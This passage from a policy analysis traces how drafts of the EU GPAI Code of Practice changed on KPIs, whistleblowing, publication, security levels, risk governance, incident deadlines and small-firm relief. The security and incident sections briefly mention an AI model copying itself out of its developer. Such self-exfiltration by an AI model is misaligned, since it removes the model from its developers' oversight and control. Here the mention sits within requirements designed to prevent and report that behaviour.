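| Framework reviews | From every six months to every 12, or sooner if risks change | Weakened | None known | *Key opportunities for improvement* opposed the six-month interval |
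| Estimating compute before training | In the first two drafts, not in the final text | Removed | None known | Some respondents called it an extra obligation |
| Warning the AI Office that a substantial risk may materialise | In the first draft, not in the final text | Removed | None known | None known |
| Sharing testing tools and methods | From a duty to a principle in the recitals | Weakened | None known | None known |
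| Relief for small firms | From lower KPI targets to lighter reports and simpler governance | Kept in a new form | The Act requires it to be possible | None known |

### Why ten Commitments can cover as much as nineteen

The second draft had 19 Commitments on systemic risk and the final text has ten, but each of the 19 has a successor. The chairs merged risk analysis with evidence collection in Commitment 3, evaluating a risk with deciding whether to proceed in Commitment 4, and documentation with public transparency in Commitment 10. They split the Commitment on notifications between Measures 1.4 and 7.7, which set deadlines for giving the AI Office a Framework and a Model Report, respectively.

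Moving a duty from a Commitment to a Measure makes little difference, because signatories promise to follow both. A duty loses much more force when it becomes an example of how a company might follow a Measure. Whistleblowing and notifications both lost their own Commitments, but only whistleblowing became an example. Security kept its own Commitment but lost its fixed target.

A Measure can also be stricter than it looks. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy, "including" introduces a minimum, so a company must cover everything listed after it. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company cannot justify a weak safeguard just by saying it suits the business.

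### Key Performance Indicators

The KPIs in the European Commission's second draft would have given the AI Office numbers to compare. For example, the chairs proposed these targets:

- other people should have reproduced half of the evaluations that a company relied on for its highest risk tier;
- engineers should spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's abilities for those evaluations as they spent on the company's largest project outside safety;
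- larger companies should spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research;
- half of the businesses licensing a model should report useful evidence about the most serious risks.

Numbers like these are easy to compare, but companies could easily manipulate them, for example by relabelling ordinary research as safety research to reach the 10% target. Under another KPI, a company's assessments of its own Framework should "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded lenient assessors.

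*Key opportunities for improvement* argued that targets for engineering hours could lock in current methods and discourage automation. This is a good objection, because a company that built a tool to do a week of adversarial testing overnight would have spent fewer hours and looked worse.

The request came before the third draft and concerned a particular kind of KPI, and the requested change was made. But the chairs removed every KPI, including ones that nobody is known to have opposed, such as a target for putting the specified security controls on all access points to unreleased model weights. The best alternative explanation is that they gave up on using KPIs. In December they had described the KPIs as preliminary and asked for feedback on them, and in their drafting principles they had warned against indicators that companies could get around. Companies probably strengthened those doubts,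 but the removal of every KPI suggests that the hours targets were not the only problem.

Some of the content remains in other forms. A KPI recommending a chief risk officer became part of the model arrangement in Measure 8.1, and one on anonymous reporting is reflected in the examples in Measure 8.3. The AI Office can also ask for more samples of test results than a Model Report contains, but it lost a simple way to show that one company was doing less than another.

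### Whistleblowing

Staff may be the first to know that a company has ignored a bad test result. The European Commission's first draft had companies promise whistleblowing channels and appropriate protection for the people who used them.

The second draft was much more specific. It committed signatories with more than 50 employees to following the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive, and the chairs listed the directive's main requirements because, they said, various stakeholders had asked them to repeat these in the Code. A company had to let people report in writing or orally, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The chairs also proposed KPIs on anonymous reporting and on how quickly a company acted.

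In the European Commission's third draft, the Commitment was shorter and had a new title, "Non-retaliation protections". It kept the central promise that companies would not retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the chairs had "seemingly stripped back" the protections, which was fair as a description of the length.

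The final text weakened the promise itself. Signatories now promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", and Measure 8.3 gives seven examples of signs of such a culture. The last two are informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who provide information about systemic risks. The examples are joined by "and/or", so a company could argue that the others are enough to show a healthy culture. That argument would be weak if the company had just dismissed a whistleblower, but the AI Office would have to judge the culture as a whole instead of citing the breach of a specific promise.

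The directive still applies, so whistleblowers keep some protection. But it protects people who report breaches of the law, and an engineer may think a model is dangerous without being able to identify a breach. The third draft's promise covered information about systemic risks in general, and it might also have helped staff in California, whom European employment laws may not protect.

No public document shows a company asking for this change. The most likely explanation is legal. Article 55 does not mention whistleblowing, so the chairs had to base the second draft's Commitment on Article 87, which applies the directive to the Act. But the first draft had described the Code as guidance on Articles 53 and 55, so people could object that a Commitment based on a different article didn't belong in it. Measure 8.3 avoids this problem by treating whistleblower protection as part of managing risk.

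This explanation does not account for the timing, because the chairs had kept a separate Commitment through three drafts under the same law. They may have received new legal advice or a complaint in a workshop. They were still interested in the subject, since they asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel on the day the final text came out.

### Publication

Under the first draft, companies would commit to publishing their Frameworks and the equivalent of today's Model Reports, with sensitive parts removed. The chairs asked participants how burdensome this would be, given that many companies already published model cards.

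When providers objected, the chairs let them publish model cards or similar documents instead of Model Reports, but kept publication as a minimum requirement and suggested deadlines. A company would publish its Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and its Model Report within five days of releasing the model in the EU.

The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Measure 10.2 of the final text has a similar condition, "if and insofar as necessary", but requires companies to publish summaries. Companies can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

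Measure 10.2 exempts Model Reports from publication if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, and Frameworks if all of a company's models are similarly safe. These exemptions would be pointless if publication were rarely necessary for other models. A company would therefore find it hard to defend the view that, because the AI Office already has the full documents, the condition is almost never met.

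The evidence of company influence is stronger here than for whistleblowing. The providers' complaint is documented, the chairs attributed the first concession to it, and each later text moved in the same direction. The drafters eventually adopted the providers' argument that compulsory publication went beyond the Act.

The rival explanation is that the argument was correct. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require them to publish risk assessments. The chairs already knew this in December, however, when they kept the publication requirement. The AI Office's lawyers may have persuaded them afterwards, with or without prompting from companies. CDT Europe and the signatories of the July letter did not get the fuller publication they wanted, but they did get the summaries.

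Companies' practice in 2026 is better than the wording of Measure 10.2 might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published compliance frameworks, though not only because of the Code, since California's law also requires large developers to publish them.

OpenAI's document supports the July letter's argument that publication helps outsiders find mistakes, since anyone can see that it lacks risk tiers for harmful manipulation. But because the document is a summary, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI left out the forecasts that the Code requires or never made them.

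### Security and the RAND levels

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Article 55 therefore requires "adequate" cybersecurity. Security that would stop an amateur hacker might not stop an intelligence agency, so the drafters had to decide which attackers a company should be able to resist.

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* offered a scale with five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is a set of protections that should probably stop a particular class of attacker:

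- **SL1:** amateurs;
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
- **SL3:** criminal organisations and insiders;
- **SL4:** most operations by the leading state hacking groups;
- **SL5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The first draft set no security target, and the chairs asked which standards should apply. In the second draft they chose RAND's SL3 and encouraged companies to aim for SL4 or higher if they expected states to try to steal their models. The third draft required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to achieve higher goals in circumstances set out in the Measures.

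The final text does not require a RAND security level. Under Measure 6.1, each company sets its own Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these external threats as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

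This is very close to RAND's description of an SL3 attacker, with euros in place of dollars. The chairs therefore dropped the SL3 label but kept the minimum requirement, which means they weakened the rule less than the label's removal suggests.

The larger loss is above the minimum, where the Code no longer specifies which level of protection is enough. A company must also protect against "other expected threat actors", taking into account its models' current and likely future capabilities. A developer with one of the world's most capable hacking models would struggle to justify not expecting foreign intelligence agencies to want it, but the developer makes the first decision about which threats to expect.

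The final text is narrower in other ways:

- **Covered assets.** The third draft covered training data, training code and algorithmic insights as well as weights. Appendix 4 of the final text is mainly about protecting weights, although a rival with the right insights might be able to build a similar model.
- **Outside reviews.** The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. Companies now need outside reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and as appropriate to the risk.
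- **Weaker models.** A model is exempt if a more capable one is available for anyone to download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The final text is more demanding than the second draft in other areas. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, a risk already recognised in the third draft. Companies must isolate models from other systems to make such copying harder, and check training data for signs of tampering.

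Appendix 4 has 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. For example, companies should encrypt stored weights to prevent unauthorised access. A company can use a different measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the choice in the Model Report.

That flexibility closely matches the request in *Key opportunities for improvement* for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" measures that distinguish between more and less sensitive assets, so companies plausibly influenced the form of the rules. But the submission did not propose dropping SL3. It also recommended that the chairs rely on technical standards where possible, whereas the final text omits most of the second draft's references to standards such as ISO 27001.

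The law explains the loss of the RAND label at least as well, because Commitment 6 now follows Article 55 almost word for word in requiring adequate protection for models and their physical infrastructure. The chairs may also have hesitated to use an American research organisation's scale as the benchmark for an EU law. The Code still cites RAND's report as an example of guidance that companies can compare themselves with in their Model Reports.

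HackerOne, a security company, claims in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text reflects many of its recommendations on adversarial testing, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, which are payments for finding flaws. HackerOne sells such services, so it had a commercial reason to request these measures and to advertise its success. The first draft already mentioned adversarial security testing, and the second added bug bounties and channels for reporting flaws, so the claim is weak evidence of HackerOne's influence unless it asked for these measures before they appeared in the drafts.

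### Who is responsible inside the company

A company can write an excellent Framework and still ignore it if the person who wants to release the model is also the one who decides whether it is safe. Commitment 8 deals with this by requiring four kinds of responsibility. Measure 8.1 lets companies organise them in their own way but describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Role | Task | Sufficient arrangement | For smaller firms |
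|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or suitable independent body | One board member |
| Ownership | Manage the risk and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products | No special rule |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | One executive with this task |
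| Assurance | Tell the board whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team | Regular reviews by the board |

Most of this structure comes from ordinary corporate risk management. The second draft named its source, the Three Lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In that model, the first line is the managers who run the business and handle the risks they create. The second line is risk specialists, who support and challenge those managers. The third is internal auditors, who report independently to the board. The final text does not name the model, but ownership, support and assurance correspond to its three lines, while the board provides oversight.

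The first draft required only that executives and the board take responsibility, for example through a risk committee. The chairs explained in December that they had received stakeholder suggestions for robust oversight, including internal audit, and had changed the language to suit different kinds of companies. They first put the details in KPIs, then dropped the KPIs and moved much of the substance into Measure 8.1.

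Separating the risk officer from the executives who run research is the strongest part of the arrangement, because an executive whose bonus depends on a release is badly placed to check whether it is safe. But only companies that rely on the presumption must separate the roles, and others can try to show that a different structure works.

The four roles in this part of the Chapter are standard in corporate governance, and the chairs could have taken them from there. Some developers already had safety officers or committees, but neither AI companies nor nonprofits can credibly claim to have invented this part. Companies had less reason to resist it, since many large firms already have internal auditors and the rule would not delay a release.

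On 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It covers how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first, and focuses on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is "greatest here".

The study interprets the Measures through their wording, the surrounding law and their purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It compares the Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The comparison supports the view that the chairs borrowed from established risk management. A checklist like this could become the standard companies follow in practice, even though the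 Code allows other arrangements.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The first two drafts required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", the phrase in Article 55. Respondents liked the Commitment but wanted to know what counted as an incident and how to report it. The final text sets deadlines for the initial report:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
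- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, not from when the incident occurs. The company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. While the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

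The chairs could take most of these deadlines from Article 73 of the Act, which already set limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems. The five-day deadline is the Chapter's main addition, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably fall under it.

The duty is stronger than in the second draft in two other ways. That draft directed companies to focus on the incidents easiest to identify and omitted breaches of fundamental rights from its examples. It required them to keep incident records for at least 12 months, whereas the final text requires five years.

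A company has no equivalent duty to warn the AI Office before anything has gone wrong. The first draft required signatories to notify it if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The second draft mentioned such warnings without a Measure to explain them, and the third draft's Commitments did not include them. The chairs had asked in the first draft what "strong reason" meant, and may have dropped the warnings because they found no workable answer. The duty to update a Model Report when its safety case no longer holds serves part of the same purpose, but only once a model has a report.

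### How often companies must review their work

The second draft required companies to assess the adequacy of their Frameworks every six months and, six months after releasing a model, to check whether they had followed them. *Key opportunities for improvement* called these assessments redundant and said they would divert safety engineers to paperwork. It recommended that companies update their documents only when a model's risks changed substantially.

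The final text requires a company to review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed. This is close to the request. But the first draft also had annual reviews, so the chairs may simply have decided their original interval was better.

The fixed interval remained for Model Reports. Companies must update a report when its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, and must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one for every risk. Developers replace their best models often, so the rule probably matters most for a model that remains its developer's most capable for an unusually long time.

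### Relief for small firms

A company with few employees can have a model with systemic risk if it has enough money for a large training run. Under the Act, codes should take account of differences in company size, and the chairs tried to do this from the first draft. The second draft set lower targets for smaller companies on several KPIs, sometimes zero.

The final text eases some duties for small and medium-sized enterprises and for slightly larger companies called "small mid-caps". Besides the simpler governance rules, these companies can provide less detail in their Model Reports if their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with finding outside evaluators or giving them access, though the Office is not required to help.

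Small firms must meet the same safety standard as larger ones. They must assess every specified risk, protect their models against the same minimum level of attacker and withhold any model whose risks are unacceptable. The relief therefore does little for a firm that can afford the paperwork but not the testing or security. It also does not help a mid-sized developer that is too large to qualify but far smaller than Google.

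### What companies opposed and did not get removed

The industry submission was unsuccessful on several points besides the six-monthly updates. It objected to giving outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, saying this went "far beyond" normal practice. The final text requires all three, although the chairs dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access", which the submission had also criticised.

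It also wanted companies to assess only the model, not the products built on it. A model that can browse the web and run code can do things it cannot do in a plain chat window, so the restriction would have hidden some risks. Appendix 3.2 still requires companies to test models under conditions that match their expected use, including with the tools they are planning or considering.

The result on monitoring after release was more mixed. The submission said it should be enough for companies to receive and investigate reports from the businesses using their models. The final text requires companies to gather information about a model's capabilities and effects themselves, and offers 11 methods to consider, from bug bounties to watching public forums for patterns of misuse. The second draft went further and would have required companies that could not get enough information by other means to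 write evidence-sharing into their licences and enforce it. The final text dropped this requirement, so a developer that sells its model mainly to other businesses may depend on what they choose to tell it.
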